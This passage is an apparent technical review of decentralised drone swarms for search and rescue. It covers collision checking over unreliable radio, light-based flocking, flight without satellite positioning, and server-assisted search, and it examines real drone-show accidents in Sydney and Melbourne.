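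In the first flights, the calculation took up to 16 milliseconds because the program started another round whenever any time was left, and each round takes about twice as long as the one before. Phillips and colleagues timed the rounds on a Raspberry Pi and fitted a curve, which predicts about 3 milliseconds for three rounds and about 6 for four, including a 5% margin. The program then started a round only if the curve predicted that it would finish in time, and the longest calculation fell to 5.3 milliseconds.

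Faster processors now allow more detailed calculations in flight. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) computes boxes for every path a vehicle is considering, so the vehicle can choose one that is safe for the period ahead. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) uses a graphics processor to find all the states from which a worst-case opponent could force a collision, quickly enough to update them as conditions change. This would cover a neighbour that suddenly turns, but the method has yet to be compared with older ones on a robot whose conditions change mid-mission. Both methods still require knowing where the neighbours are.

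### Sending every drone to one point

In the test flights, the drones all flew at the same height and tracked a target on the ground over an area of 7,800 square metres. Phillips and colleagues planned this mission so that it would not set off the alarm. The ground station then ordered all the drones to fly to the same point at the same height, as a faulty swarm controller might. As the drones sped up, their boxes grew and began to overlap, and the drones braked.

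The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened. Two drones flying head-on at top speed are 64 metres apart 3.2 seconds before impact. The pair in the earlier braking example needed only 25 metres to stop, so the average warning was ample. The paper doesn't give the shortest warning, which matters more for safety.

Sending all the drones to the same point is in one way an easy test, because once all the boxes overlap, a drone brakes if it receives a box from any of its seven neighbours. If each message has a 60% chance of arriving, a drone has only a 0.16% chance of receiving nothing in a given round, compared with 40% when two drones meet alone.

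### What the radio delivered

That 60% is the average share of messages that each drone received. Delays were also long. In an eight-drone flight in the first phase of testing, each drone's average delay was between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, and every message that arrived did so within a second. In the second phase, each drone's longest delay was between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds. Phillips and colleagues had shortened the computing time before the second phase, but they give no reason for the longer delays. Two of the eight drones also had much more variable delays than the rest, even though the hardware and software were identical.

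Radio works far better indoors. In *SwarmNxt* (Toumieh, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), six drones flew in an arena 8 metres square and lost only 0.2% of messages. The drones avoided each other by exchanging planned paths, and did not collide in about two hours of flying. But cameras around the arena measured their positions, and a central computer passed these on. Tran and colleagues had reported average delays of 1 to 3 milliseconds and assumed that every message would eventually arrive. Phillips and colleagues had chosen the 4-second window and the half-second interval in a simulator with an ideal network, which could not have revealed the problem.

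Computing power hardly limits the size of the swarm. Every half second, a drone has to calculate one box, then decode and check one box from each neighbour. Phillips and colleagues calculated from the first phase's timings that a Raspberry Pi could keep up with 3,968 drones. Checking a box took much longer in the second phase, for which the same formula gives about 630. The radios could support far fewer drones than either figure, as Phillips and colleagues acknowledge.

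Mesh broadcasts explain much of the difference. According to Digi, which makes the XBee radios, a module running its DigiMesh software sends each broadcast four times by default, and every module that receives it repeats it four times. Eight drones sending two boxes a second would produce 16 × 8 × 4 = 512 transmissions a second, and sixteen drones would produce 2,048. Each module waits a random time before repeating a message so that transmissions are less likely to overlap, and this wait adds delay. Receivers do not acknowledge broadcasts, so a drone gets no confirmation that the others received its box.

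XBee modules support Zigbee, another mesh standard, but Digi's *Broadcast transmissions* gives a limit of about one broadcast a second for a whole Zigbee network. The drones received far more than that, so they were probably not using Zigbee, though the paper does not name the software.

Faster radios are only a partial solution. *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs* (2026) found that the data rate between drones varied widely in flight, and predicts that larger swarms will need to share radio frequencies more carefully. Phillips and colleagues rejected more capable radios because their power use would severely shorten flights. For very large swarms, they suggest giving each drone its own time slot for sending.

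### Are five messages enough?

If 40% of messages are lost, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Phillips and colleagues conclude that if a drone sends five boxes before a collision, there is a 99% chance that the other drone receives at least one. This calculation assumes that each loss is independent of the last, and it covers only one pair of drones.

Radio losses tend to come in bursts. Munir, Lin and colleagues (*Addressing Burstiness for Reliable Communication and Latency Bound Generation*, 2010) sent 3.6 million messages over every link of an indoor network of 48 low-power radios. Among the links that delivered 99% of their messages, about a third lost five or more in a row at least once. If the losses had been independent, the chance of this on any one such link would have been about 1 in 3,000. Rusak and Levis (*On the Scaling Properties of Low Power Wireless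 Links*, 2008) found bursts at every time scale they examined, from a tenth of a second to 100 seconds.

The half-second interval between boxes gives some protection, because waiting half a second before resending avoids many of the losses, according to an earlier finding that both papers cite. But it would not help against longer interruptions. Flight measurements in *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026) showed a mesh link between drones dropping out for stretches at a time.

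The table shows how much this could matter. The radio loses 40% of messages overall in every row, but the chance that one loss follows another varies. The last column gives the chance of contact across all 28 pairs that eight drones can form, assuming the pairs are independent and one particular drone in each pair must receive the other's box.

| Chance that the next message is lost after a loss | Average interruption | Contact within five messages, one pair | Contact in all 28 pairs |
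|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (independent losses) | 0.8 s | 99.0% | 75% |
| 60% | 1.25 s | 94.8% | 23% |
| 80% | 2.5 s | 83.6% | under 1% |

The 28 pairs are rarely all on a collision course at once, so the last column describes a worst case. But even if message losses were independent, the drones would need nine messages rather than five to reach 99% for all the pairs. Sending nine at half-second intervals takes 4 seconds, the whole length of the window.

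A drone that receives no boxes keeps flying, since only an overlap makes it brake. Braking whenever a neighbour goes silent would stop the mission, because with seven neighbours and 40% losses, a drone misses at least one box in 97% of rounds. Even if drones braked only after missing five boxes in a row from the same neighbour, there would be a 44% chance at any moment that at least one of the eight would have to stop.

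### How often the drones must check

Phillips and colleagues also turned the five-message argument into a rule for the interval between checks. Suppose a drone sends the first box that shows a collision, and the collision will happen when that box expires, 4 seconds later. The drone sends its fifth box four intervals after the first, and it arrives after a further radio delay. It is useful only if it arrives before the collision:

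4 × interval + delay ≤ 4 seconds

The longest safe interval is therefore (4 − delay) / 4, but equation 12 in the paper gives (4 + delay) / 4. This appears to be a sign error. Equation 9 defines the time left as the box's expiry time minus its arrival time, so a longer delay leaves less time, yet equation 12 would allow drones with a slower radio to check less often.

| Radio delay | Longest interval, published rule | Longest interval, corrected rule |
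|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 1.08 s | 0.93 s |
| 0.6 s | 1.15 s | 0.85 s |
| 2.0 s | 1.50 s | 0.50 s |
| 2.8 s | 1.70 s | 0.30 s |

The drones checked for collisions every half second, which satisfies the corrected rule for delays of up to 2 seconds. In the second phase, seven of the eight drones recorded worst-case delays longer than 2 seconds. If every message took 2.8 seconds, only three of the five boxes would arrive in time, and the chance of contact would fall from 99% to 94%, even if losses were independent.

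Neither version of the rule leaves time to brake. Two drones closing at 20 metres a second need 25 metres to stop, so they have to start braking 1.25 seconds before they would meet. If the rule includes this braking time, a delay of 0.6 seconds allows an interval of 0.54 seconds, just longer than the one the drones used, but with a delay of 2.8 seconds no interval is short enough.

In another respect the rule is too strict, because the receiver compares a neighbour's old box with its own new one, which reaches further into the future. If two drones fly head-on at top speed, a box that is 2.8 seconds old still overlaps the receiver's new box when they are 67 metres apart, more than 3 seconds before they would meet. This probably explains why the method worked better outdoors than the corrected rule predicts. But the overlap depends on both drones holding their course, and an old box is least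 reliable when a neighbour has just turned.

Both ways of correcting for long delays have drawbacks. Checking more often puts more messages on a radio network that already loses 40% of them. Looking further ahead makes the boxes larger, and with a 6-second window, two hovering drones would set off the alarm if they were less than 21 metres apart. In *Co-Regulated Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Uncrewed Aircraft System Swarms*, by the same research group, seven drones adjusted how often they sent messages and updated their controls to suit conditions. They used fewer resources, and the onboard collision check worked better.

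### What 140 successes can show

Phillips and colleagues use the number 140 in three ways. In the abstract, it is the number of flights by individual drones, including six flights by the whole swarm of eight. In the introduction, it is the number of flights across six swarm deployments, and in the results, it is the number of deliberate attempts to force a collision. Six flights of eight drones make only 48 individual flights, so if the abstract is right, the other 92 must have involved fewer drones. The team tests up to three drones in a netted outdoor enclosure and larger swarms at a farm, according to Ideus (2023) in *Student of NSRI*.

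The count matters because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of independent trials. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for an event's probability at about 3/n after n trials without the event. For 140 forced collisions without a miss, that is 3/140, or about 2%, so the drones might still miss up to one collision in 50.

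But when the ground station sends eight drones to one point, their reactions are not independent, because the drones share the same weather, radio conditions and command. If only the six swarm flights count as independent trials, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with n = 6, gives an upper limit of 39% on the miss rate. The right limit probably lies between the two, since the ground station could force several collisions in one flight. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent trials without a miss.

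The limit also applies only to encounters like the ones tested, which took place in the open with working satellite navigation and the same software on every drone. It does not cover two drones that meet after a ridge has blocked their radios, or a helicopter that broadcasts no box. Phillips and colleagues describe the method as sound for assured swarm safety, which goes further than their evidence, but they showed that small drones can check for collisions themselves over an unreliable radio network and stop in time in the situations tried.

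### Starting again after a stop

The drones braked without central control, but each one then hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear over the long-range radio. That is a sensible precaution for a test flight. Over the forest, a drone that braked out of the ground station's reach would hover until its battery ran low, leaving its strip unsearched. A false alarm there would have the same effect, and the paper gives no false alarm rate.

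Letting the drones restart by themselves is harder than letting them stop. Two drones that brake 10 metres apart still have overlapping boxes while they hover, so the rule that stopped them would keep them there. To restart, they would have to agree on which one moves first and in which direction, over the same radio network that loses 40% of their messages. Phillips and colleagues suggest that future versions plan a new path around the conflict instead of stopping, which would disrupt the mission less. A drone flying a new path soon leaves the box it last broadcast, so its neighbours would need to receive its next box promptly.

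## Flight tests without radio messages, without satellite positioning or with a partial server

The eight drones in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* checked for collisions over a radio network, and relied on satellite positioning and on a ground station to signal them to start moving again. Other teams have flown swarms without radio messages or without satellite positioning, and one team moved part of the work back to a central computer to test whether that made a search faster.

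### Detecting neighbours by their lights

The Multi-Robot Systems Group at the Czech Technical University in Prague uses light instead of radio in its UVDAR (ultraviolet direction and ranging) system. Each drone carries ultraviolet LEDs on its outer points and one or two cameras with filters that let through only near-ultraviolet light. Sunlight makes infrared markers hard to see outdoors, but the ultraviolet LEDs appear in the filtered pictures as bright dots on a dark background. A dot's position in the picture gives the neighbour's direction, and the spacing between dots on the same drone gives its distance, because a drone looks smaller when it is further away. Drones can also be identified by the rate at which their LEDs blink. The cameras can reliably distinguish only six rates, so larger swarms have to reuse them.

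In *Bio-Inspired Compact Swarms of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles without Communication and External Localization*, Petráček, Walter and colleagues (2020) flew four drones with this system over open ground. Each drone moved towards the average position of the neighbours it detected, matched their speed and direction, and backed away from any that came too close. These rules come from Boids, a computer model of flocking birds. Another rule steered every drone towards the same series of goals. The drones used satellite positioning to steady themselves but sent each other no data.

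A drone's estimate of a neighbour's position was typically off by 1.16 metres in distance and 0.17 radians (about 10 degrees) in direction. At a distance of 10 metres, that angular error puts the neighbour 1.7 metres to one side of its true position. The overall position error was also 1.7 metres. The closest any two drones came was 2.04 metres from centre to centre. Each was more than half a metre across, so the gap between them was smaller than the typical position error. In the team's simulations, errors of this kind made the spacing oscillate, and the smallest distance between drones fell steeply as the errors grew.

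Exchanging satellite positions by radio can be worse at such close range. Ordinary satellite positioning can be up to 5 metres out, according to Petráček and colleagues, and a drone that compares its own position with a neighbour's is subject to both drones' errors. The team still used shared positions to fly three drones among artificial trees, and no drone came within 2.18 metres of another drone or an obstacle. The drones were given the positions of the trees in advance, so the flight tested the flocking rules but not the drones' ability to sense their surroundings.

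### Searching hills and dunes

Horyna, Baca and colleagues (2022), in *Decentralized swarms of unmanned aerial vehicles for search and rescue operations*, used the same lights for a search and added short messages to the blinking. Each drone signals a direction of travel and a single bit for whether there is a sighting. The swarm therefore works without radio but still depends on messages between drones.

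To keep its spacing, each drone adds up a pull or a push for every neighbour:

pull = 1 − (desired distance / actual distance)

If drones are meant to stay 7 metres apart, a neighbour 14 metres away pulls with a strength of 0.5. One at 3.5 metres pushes with a strength of 1, and one at 2 metres with 2.5. A single pull never exceeds 1, but the combined pull of many distant neighbours can outweigh the push of a close one. In a simulation of 100 drones, this squeezed the swarm into tight clumps when each drone responded to all neighbours within a large radius. With a small radius, the swarm tended to split. Horyna and colleagues therefore have each drone respond only to the nearest neighbour in each direction and ignore any drones behind that neighbour.

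A drone decides whether to pass on a sighting by calculating a score:

score = w × own sighting + (1 − w) × share of neighbours reporting one

The drone's own sighting counts as 1 if it has seen the object and 0 if it has not, and the weight w falls while the drone's information disagrees with its neighbours'. With a threshold of 0.4 and w at 0.5, a drone that has seen nothing passes the sighting on only if more than 80% of its neighbours report it. If w has fallen to 0.2, half of them are enough. A sighting can therefore spread through drones that have not seen the object, and the whole swarm turns towards it. A drone drops its own sighting if too few of the neighbours closer to the object confirm it. This could dismiss a sighting of a real person, as could the unanimous vote that Giacomossi and colleagues used.

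In the largest flight, 14 drones climbed grassy hills at up to 1 metre a second without a collision, though they shared satellite positions instead of using the lights. Nine drones then flew over desert dunes with the lights. An operator gave only one drone the planned route, and the others followed. They came across three objects that the researchers had put out. At two of them, the nearest drone left the swarm and landed beside the object. At the third, the swarm correctly rejected the sighting and returned to its route. The swarm stayed together without collisions, although the harsh desert light made the position estimates less accurate. It finished with seven searchers because each find takes a drone out of the search. In the last tests, four drones with software for recognising people searched for two people near their path.

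Horyna and colleagues also report problems from their outdoor work. Drones collided because satellite positions drifted or radio messages failed, which is partly why the team prefers lights. Some rangefinders, which measure height above the ground, overheated in the desert and triggered an automatic landing. Every drone carried the same type, so heat could have brought down several at once. The team responded by measuring height with a barometer as well. Strong wind also forced landings, and sometimes too many or too few drones left the swarm to inspect an object.

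### Range, blocked views, sun and smoke

The lights work up to 15 metres away, but Petráček and colleagues recommend staying within 10 metres. Ten drones in a line 10 metres apart span only 90 metres, so the method suits a compact group better than drones spread over separate strips of forest.

The short range also limits speed. Suppose two drones fly straight at each other, must stay 5 metres apart and can each brake at 4 metres per second squared. If they detect each other at 10 metres, they together have 5 metres in which to stop, so each can fly no faster than about 4.5 metres a second. At 15 metres a second each, they would have to detect each other 61 metres apart.

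Trunks and other drones can block a drone's view of its neighbours. Petráček and colleagues found that this did not destabilise their small swarms, because a hidden drone still influences the drones in between, whose movements the others can detect. But their argument that the rules prevent collisions assumes that every drone detects all its neighbours. A drone that detects no others flies on, just like one that receives no radio messages. A drone with working motors and failed LEDs would therefore be more dangerous than one that lands.

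The desert flights and later work from the same group show that sunlight also interferes with the sensor, although Petráček and colleagues describe it as independent of outside light. Vrba, Walter and colleagues (2025) report in *FIMD* that glare around tree silhouettes and reflections inside the lens can look like LEDs, so the software discards any dots close to the sun in the picture. If two drones fly side by side in the early morning, the western one may lose sight of the eastern one, which is in front of the sun, while the eastern one can still detect its neighbour. Only the eastern drone would then move away if they came too close. Because the sun is in the same direction for every drone, the whole swarm may lose sight of its eastern neighbours at the same time.

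Smoke could be worse because fine smoke scatters short wavelengths, such as ultraviolet, more than longer ones. The Prague team flew over open ground, hills and dunes, so its tests do not show how far the lights would reach near a forest fire.

Drones with two cameras have to stay at about the same height to keep each other in view, and flocking in three dimensions takes three or four cameras, according to *A Minimalistic 3D Self-Organized UAV Flocking Approach for Desert Exploration* (2024). Giving each of ten drones its own height protects them when the radio fails, but would make it harder for them to see each other's LEDs. In the 2020 flights, each camera used about 30% of one processor thread at 20 pictures a second. Vrba and colleagues have since made finding the LEDs at least a hundred times faster.

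Some researchers are trying to fly swarms without lights on the drones. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) uses laser scanners and a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

### When satellite positioning drops out

The drones with ultraviolet lights still used satellite positioning to hold themselves steady. Without it, a drone can track its movement by following features on the ground with a camera. The Prague group's *Agile Swarming of UAVs in GNSS-denied Plain Environments Without Explicit Communication* describes a swarm that flies fast using only onboard sensors, with the drones helping to correct each other's estimates. Smooth sand or water may have no features to follow, which leaves the drone with only its motion sensors. Their small errors build up until it drifts away.

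Horyna, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)*, use the other drones as the reference instead of the ground. Each drone goes through the same steps:

1. It measures the relative positions of its neighbours ten times a second.
2. It calculates the point that is 10 metres from each of them, or the best compromise if no such point exists. With two neighbours there are two such points, and it takes the nearer one.
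3. It estimates its own position and speed relative to that point, using its tilt to fill in the movement between measurements.
4. It flies towards the point, at half a metre a second for every metre it is away, with an adjustment for its relative speed.

Three drones following these steps settle into a triangle with sides of 10 metres. The drones cannot detect from their relative positions whether the whole triangle is moving, so they can drift together at any speed while each calculates that it is holding its place.

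To test this, the researchers flew three drones that hovered by satellite positioning, then switched all three to the new method at once. The group drifted 100 metres, at up to 7 metres a second, and stayed together without a collision. The dropout was simulated, as the satellite receivers and the radio were still working. The drones shared their satellite positions, and the software turned these into relative positions with added noise to imitate a laser scanner, which avoided risking expensive sensors in a crash. The flight therefore tested the control method, but it is weaker evidence for the ultraviolet lights, because the software assumed measurement errors of about 0.3 metres and the lights gave errors of more than a metre.

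The claim in the paper's full title, that swarms adapt better to dropouts than a single robot, is based on a simulation. In ten runs of each version, four drones without the method drifted in different directions and moved apart faster and faster, while four drones with it stayed together and drifted more slowly. Eight drones with the method drifted more slowly still. One reason is that the errors of different drones partly cancel out. If the errors were independent, the average error of eight drones would be about 30% smaller than that of four. A steady wind pushes every drone the same way, so its effect would not cancel out.

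A larger swarm is also more likely to include a drone that can recognise something on the ground, such as a tuft of grass, and that drone could in principle steady the whole group. If each drone independently had a 10% chance of recognising something at a given moment, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one drone in a group of ten did.

Staying together prevents collisions within the swarm, but a group moving at 7 metres a second could still hit a tree or leave its permitted area. Drift would also cause errors in the search. With search strips 20 metres wide, a drone that drifted 100 metres would cross five of them, and if it kept recording ground as searched, it would record the wrong ground. The method makes most sense for crossing a short stretch without positioning, or for flying over water, where the drones cannot land.

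### HiveMind and the case for a server

Horyna and colleagues removed shared infrastructure to make swarms more reliable. By contrast, Hu, Bruno and colleagues (2020) argue in *HiveMind* that a swarm searches better if a central computer does the heavy computation. At Cornell University, they flew 16 small drones over a baseball field to find 15 tennis balls and, in a second task, to count 25 people walking about. The drones flew at 4 metres a second and took a photo every second.

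Hu and colleagues compared three designs. In the centralised one, the drones sent every photo over Wi-Fi to 12 servers, which looked for balls or people. In the decentralised one, each drone analysed its own photos and compared its finds with its neighbours' to remove duplicates. In HiveMind, the mixed design, each drone used a simple program to pick out photos with round or human-shaped objects and sent only those to the servers.

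The servers use serverless computing, a style of cloud computing in which software starts a small program for each photo on whichever server is free and closes it soon afterwards, so nobody has to reserve a server in advance.

| | Photos analysed on servers | Photos analysed on the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the balls | 74 s | 141 s |
| Average battery left after finding the balls | 73.2% | 29.8% |
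| Balls found | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| People counted | 25 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Analysis time for the slowest 1% of photos of people | over 159 ms | over 2,006 ms |

Analysing photos left the drones' processors too busy to steer properly. Two of the 16 drones crashed during the search for balls, and in the second task most of the swarm ran out of battery before covering the field, so the swarm missed seven people. HiveMind was about as fast as the centralised design at one photo a second, and faster when the drones flew at 6 metres a second and took two photos a second. It also used far less radio capacity. Hu and colleagues estimate that their Wi-Fi router could support 26 drones under the centralised design and about 150 under HiveMind.

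Randomly chosen drones were forced to land to test how HiveMind responds to failures. Each drone sent a heartbeat every second, and if the controller received none from a drone for three seconds, it divided that drone's remaining area among its neighbours. Losing two drones lengthened the two tasks by 10% and 12%, and losing three lengthened them by about 25%.

HiveMind's weak point is its onboard filter. If the filter misses a person, the drone never sends the photo to the servers, and nobody can find the mistake until the drone lands with the photo still in its memory. Retraining the filters on the whole swarm's mistakes eliminated these misses. But the balls lay in the same places and the people walked the same routes every time, so the retrained filters were tested on much the same scenes as before.

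The comparison is strong evidence that analysing photos on a weak processor can ruin a search. The drones' 1 GHz processors also handled steering, whereas the Prague drones carry a separate flight controller that keeps basic stabilisation off the main computer. The results are weaker evidence about decentralised control itself, because a central controller divided the field and reassigned the work in all three designs. Hu and colleagues also never cut the radio link, the failure that decentralised control is meant to survive. They left obstacle avoidance on the drones even in the centralised design, because a network delay could cause a crash.

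### Later comparisons

Patterson, Pigorovsky and colleagues (2021), from the same laboratory, repeated the work on a larger scale in *A Hardware-Software Stack for Serverless Edge Swarms*, running each search task 50 times to compare the centralised and decentralised designs. Drones that analysed their own photos again failed to finish counting people. Central analysis was faster for most of ten separate jobs, though obstacle avoidance worked better on the drones. The network again limited central analysis, becoming congested once more than a few drones sent photos at the highest resolution. An improved HiveMind was 56% better on average than the centralised design. Simulations extended the result to 1,000 drones, but they assumed that network capacity would grow with the swarm.

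How soon a central design runs out of radio capacity depends on what the drones send. Position updates need little capacity. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* reports a delay of about 26 milliseconds for 49 drones under central control, during which a drone flying at 15 metres a second moves 0.4 metres.

*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, a newer comparison of coordination methods, simulates swarms that take off and fly into formation under four levels of difficulty, with 120 runs for each combination of method and difficulty. The table gives the median number of time steps until 95% of the formation was in place. The decentralised method shown is a tuned auction in which drones can reset their bids.

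| Conditions | Ideal central controller | Tuned auction | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94 | 101 | 7% |
| Normal | 95 | 104 | 9% |
| Hard | 96 | 128 | 33% |
| Brutal | 100 | 183 | 83% |

The tuned auction succeeded in 99% of runs under the worst conditions, while a similar auction without the reset succeeded in 5%. The choice of decentralised method therefore mattered more than the choice between central and decentralised control. The central controller is an idealised benchmark, and a real one would also lose messages.

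Decentralised control can also be faster. In *Safe and Energy-Aware Decentralized PDE-Constrained Optimization-Based Control of Multi-UAVs* (2026), drones that put out wildfires responded sooner under decentralised control, but used more battery and water because each ignored what its neighbours would contribute. With ten drones, the central controller took 0.26 seconds per calculation, but a drone typically needs a new command every 0.1 seconds.

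### The designs side by side

| Design | Largest flight | What it needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positions shared by radio | 14 drones over hills | Working radio and accurate positions | Drones collide or scatter, as in some of the Prague team's earlier tests |
| Ultraviolet lights | 9 drones over dunes | A clear view within 10 to 15 metres, away from the sun | Drones ignore neighbours they cannot detect, and the swarm may break up |
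| Relative positions only | 3 drones, with imitated sensors | At least one neighbour in view | A drone on its own drifts away |
| All photos analysed on servers | 16 drones over a baseball field | Enough radio capacity for every photo | Untested; drones would still avoid obstacles, but nobody would check their photos |
| HiveMind | 16 drones over a baseball field | A link for selected photos and new assignments | Untested; drones could still flag photos, but nobody would reassign a failed drone's area |

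The last two designs gave the best search results but depend most on a link to the ground, so they suit a sports field with a router better than a valley after an earthquake. The Prague team suggests using the lights as a backup for the radio, which makes sense, since radio jamming does not affect light and sunlight does not affect radio. But a jammer could block the radio and satellite positioning together. Ten drones on separate strips would then have to come within about 10 metres of each other to use the lights, without knowing exactly where they were.

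## The record from real operations

Researchers set up all the flights described so far and could call them off if something went wrong. Rescue services also fly drones in real emergencies, routinely in some countries. In Norway, volunteers now fly them in almost every search, and the Red Cross took part in nearly 1,500 searches with drones in 2025 (Trong-Johansen and Huse, 2026, *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg*).

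The rescues with the fullest public accounts each involved a single drone. In June 2026, police in Australia's Snowy Mountains asked the state fire service to help look for two overdue hikers. A drone operator at a command post began searching the area in a grid, and the crew found the pair using a drone with image-recognition software (Fire and Rescue NSW, 2026). In November 2025, rescuers on the Greek island of Skiathos used a drone and thermal imaging software to locate two tourists trapped on a cliff, according to COLLARIS (2026), a European civil protection network. The crew had a 4G link to the command centre as a safeguard against failures, and the agencies coordinated by telephone and radio.

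Rega, the Swiss air rescue service, has a drone that flies itself. According to About Switzerland, a government website, it scans a preset area from 80 to 100 metres above the ground, using a thermal camera and a device that can locate a mobile phone. It runs this pre-programmed search alone, without coordinating with other drones.

### Several drones under one pilot

Police forces and security firms have gone further towards flying several drones at once. Many US police forces keep drones in docks around a city and send them to emergency calls. By February 2026, more than 1,000 US public safety agencies had permission to run such a programme, according to the digital rights group EFF. As of March, only 14 had permission for one pilot to fly several drones at once, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). The drone maker Skydio announced that month that its software for flying several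 drones was in use and reaching more agencies.

With that software, one pilot supervises up to four drones from a command centre. Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* gives the example of a long police operation in which the pilot calls in a second drone. The second drone covers the gap in surveillance when the first leaves to recharge, but this depends on the pilot and fails if the pilot loses contact with the second drone.

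| Operator | Drones in the air | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and Rescue NSW, Snowy Mountains | 1 | Operator at a command post |
| Greek rescuers, Skiathos | 1 | Drone crew linked to a command centre |
| Rega, Switzerland | 1 | Pre-programmed search pattern |
| US police with Skydio drones | Up to 4 per pilot | Central, through the pilot |
| Titan Protection, US security firm | Up to 4 per pilot | Central oversight of automated flights |
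| Sunflower Labs, US security firm | Up to 6 per pilot | Central oversight of automated flights |
| Chinese flood response, August 2026 | 47 | Unknown |

The numbers for the two security firms are the most their approvals allow, and the firms may usually fly fewer. DroneXL's *Nepal Asks Abroad For Cargo Drones As China Flies 47 Next Door* (2026) gives the Chinese total of 47 drones, but the total would be the same whether they flew as a swarm or each had its own pilot.

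None of these accounts describes drones that coordinated without a central controller. A decentralised swarm may have taken part in a real rescue without anyone describing how it worked, but the public evidence still comes from tests and demonstrations. In August 2025, companies and agencies spent more than two days in Fort Worth, Texas, flying drones and helicopters together to show how they might fight wildfires (Magill, 2025, *Fire Swarm 2*). A month later, *Fire Tech Brief* (Moore, 2025) described swarms for search and rescue as products that companies and universities were still developing.

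Real searches also involve aircraft that none of the tests in the previous sections included. On 7 July 2025, during the flood response in Kerrville, Texas, a search drone malfunctioned and collided with a military rescue helicopter, which had to make an emergency landing. The drone was part of the search, according to DroneXL's *Search & Rescue*, although officials first blamed an unauthorised hobby drone. Drones that avoid each other by exchanging messages cannot avoid a helicopter that sends them none unless they detect it themselves or receive its position from another source.

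### The failure over Darling Harbour

The largest groups of drones that fly regularly in public fly in light shows. On the evening of 25 May 2026, the British company Skymagic flew about 1,000 drones over Cockle Bay, in Sydney's Darling Harbour, for the Vivid Sydney festival. Soon after the start, many drones drifted out of formation and 89 came down, 83 into the water and six onto the boardwalk. Nobody was hurt, and the organisers replaced the remaining shows with fireworks, according to DroneXL (2026).

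Eighty-three drones fell into Sydney Harbour after losing their connection, according to GB News' *Onlookers run for cover as drones nosedive into Sydney Harbour*. Radio interference has been blamed for the failure, the robotics researchers Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts note in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026). Skymagic said that no drone left the safety boundary, while a witness told reporters that some fell within metres of people. Both accounts can be right only if the boundary was very close to those people.

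The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2026) lists the accident as a collision with terrain and a data-link occurrence. It has not stated a cause, so radio interference remains an unconfirmed explanation. The ATSB planned to finish its report in the last quarter of 2026.

If that explanation is correct, the accident is a clear example of common-cause failure, because a single disturbance brought down 89 drones. Even if one drone in a hundred failed independently during every show, only about ten of 1,000 would come down. Landing on the spot is sensible for a single drone that has lost contact, but when 89 do it together, the crew has no time to choose a better place for each.

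Mejias and Roberts argue that engineers pay too little attention to what happens after a failure. They want aircraft that can compare possible landing sites and pick the one with the lowest risk to people. In a swarm, ten drones that make the same comparison will pick the same clearing. They would then have to agree on a landing order, which could be difficult if they were landing because their radio link had failed.

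### How 427 drones fell in Melbourne

The ATSB has finished investigating an earlier and larger loss, which shows in much more detail how a common cause spreads through a group. On 14 July 2023, a company launched 500 drones for a show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 ended up in the water. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) attributes the losses to wind.

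The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres a second. Shortly before launch, the pilot measured 6 to 7 metres a second at ground level but took no reading at the height where the drones would fly. Over the harbour, the wind was more than twice the limit. The drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart on stored paths and had no sensors for avoiding each other, so avoiding collisions depended on every drone keeping to its path and timing.

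| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command, which starts a ten-second countdown |
| About 18:30:40 | 45 drones show errors for being out of position |
| About 18:31:10 | Another 78 show the same error, and the group starts moving out over the water |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position, but has not selected any drones, so nothing happens |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches every connected drone |
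| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The pilot took a little over a minute after the first errors to give a working command, and by then drones were already colliding. Ordering all the drones home would probably have caused more collisions, because they could not sense obstacles. Ordering them to land would have put the ones over the harbour in the water.

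The ground station's screen had displayed the wind speed throughout, calculated from how far the drones tilted and how fast their motors turned, but it gave no alarm when the wind passed the limit. Neither pilot knew about the display, which the manufacturer had added in a software update. The pilot in command told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had noticed it.

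These accidents provide little evidence about whether decentralised control works. Show drones do not coordinate with each other, so shows do not test the methods that a search swarm relies on. Shows are also unusually prone to collisions because the drones fly so close together. A position error of 2 metres can cause a collision between drones 1.5 metres apart, but hardly matters to drones on strips 20 metres wide. Decentralised swarms can also fail in ways that a show cannot, for example when the swarm splits and the two groups end up with conflicting records.

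Drones in a decentralised swarm can still fail from a common cause. Ten identical search drones have the same wind limit, so a gust too strong for one is too strong for all of them, however they make decisions. Decentralised control could help them respond, since each drone can estimate the wind from its own tilt and turn back without waiting for a pilot to notice a wind reading. Flying two different types of drone would reduce the shared weakness, but would require more training and spare parts.

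### People supervising many drones

During the emergency in Melbourne, the crew had to interpret hundreds of warnings in under two minutes. The pilot reported up to ten autopilot failures at once and had never previously had more than one. The evidence from normal operations is more encouraging.

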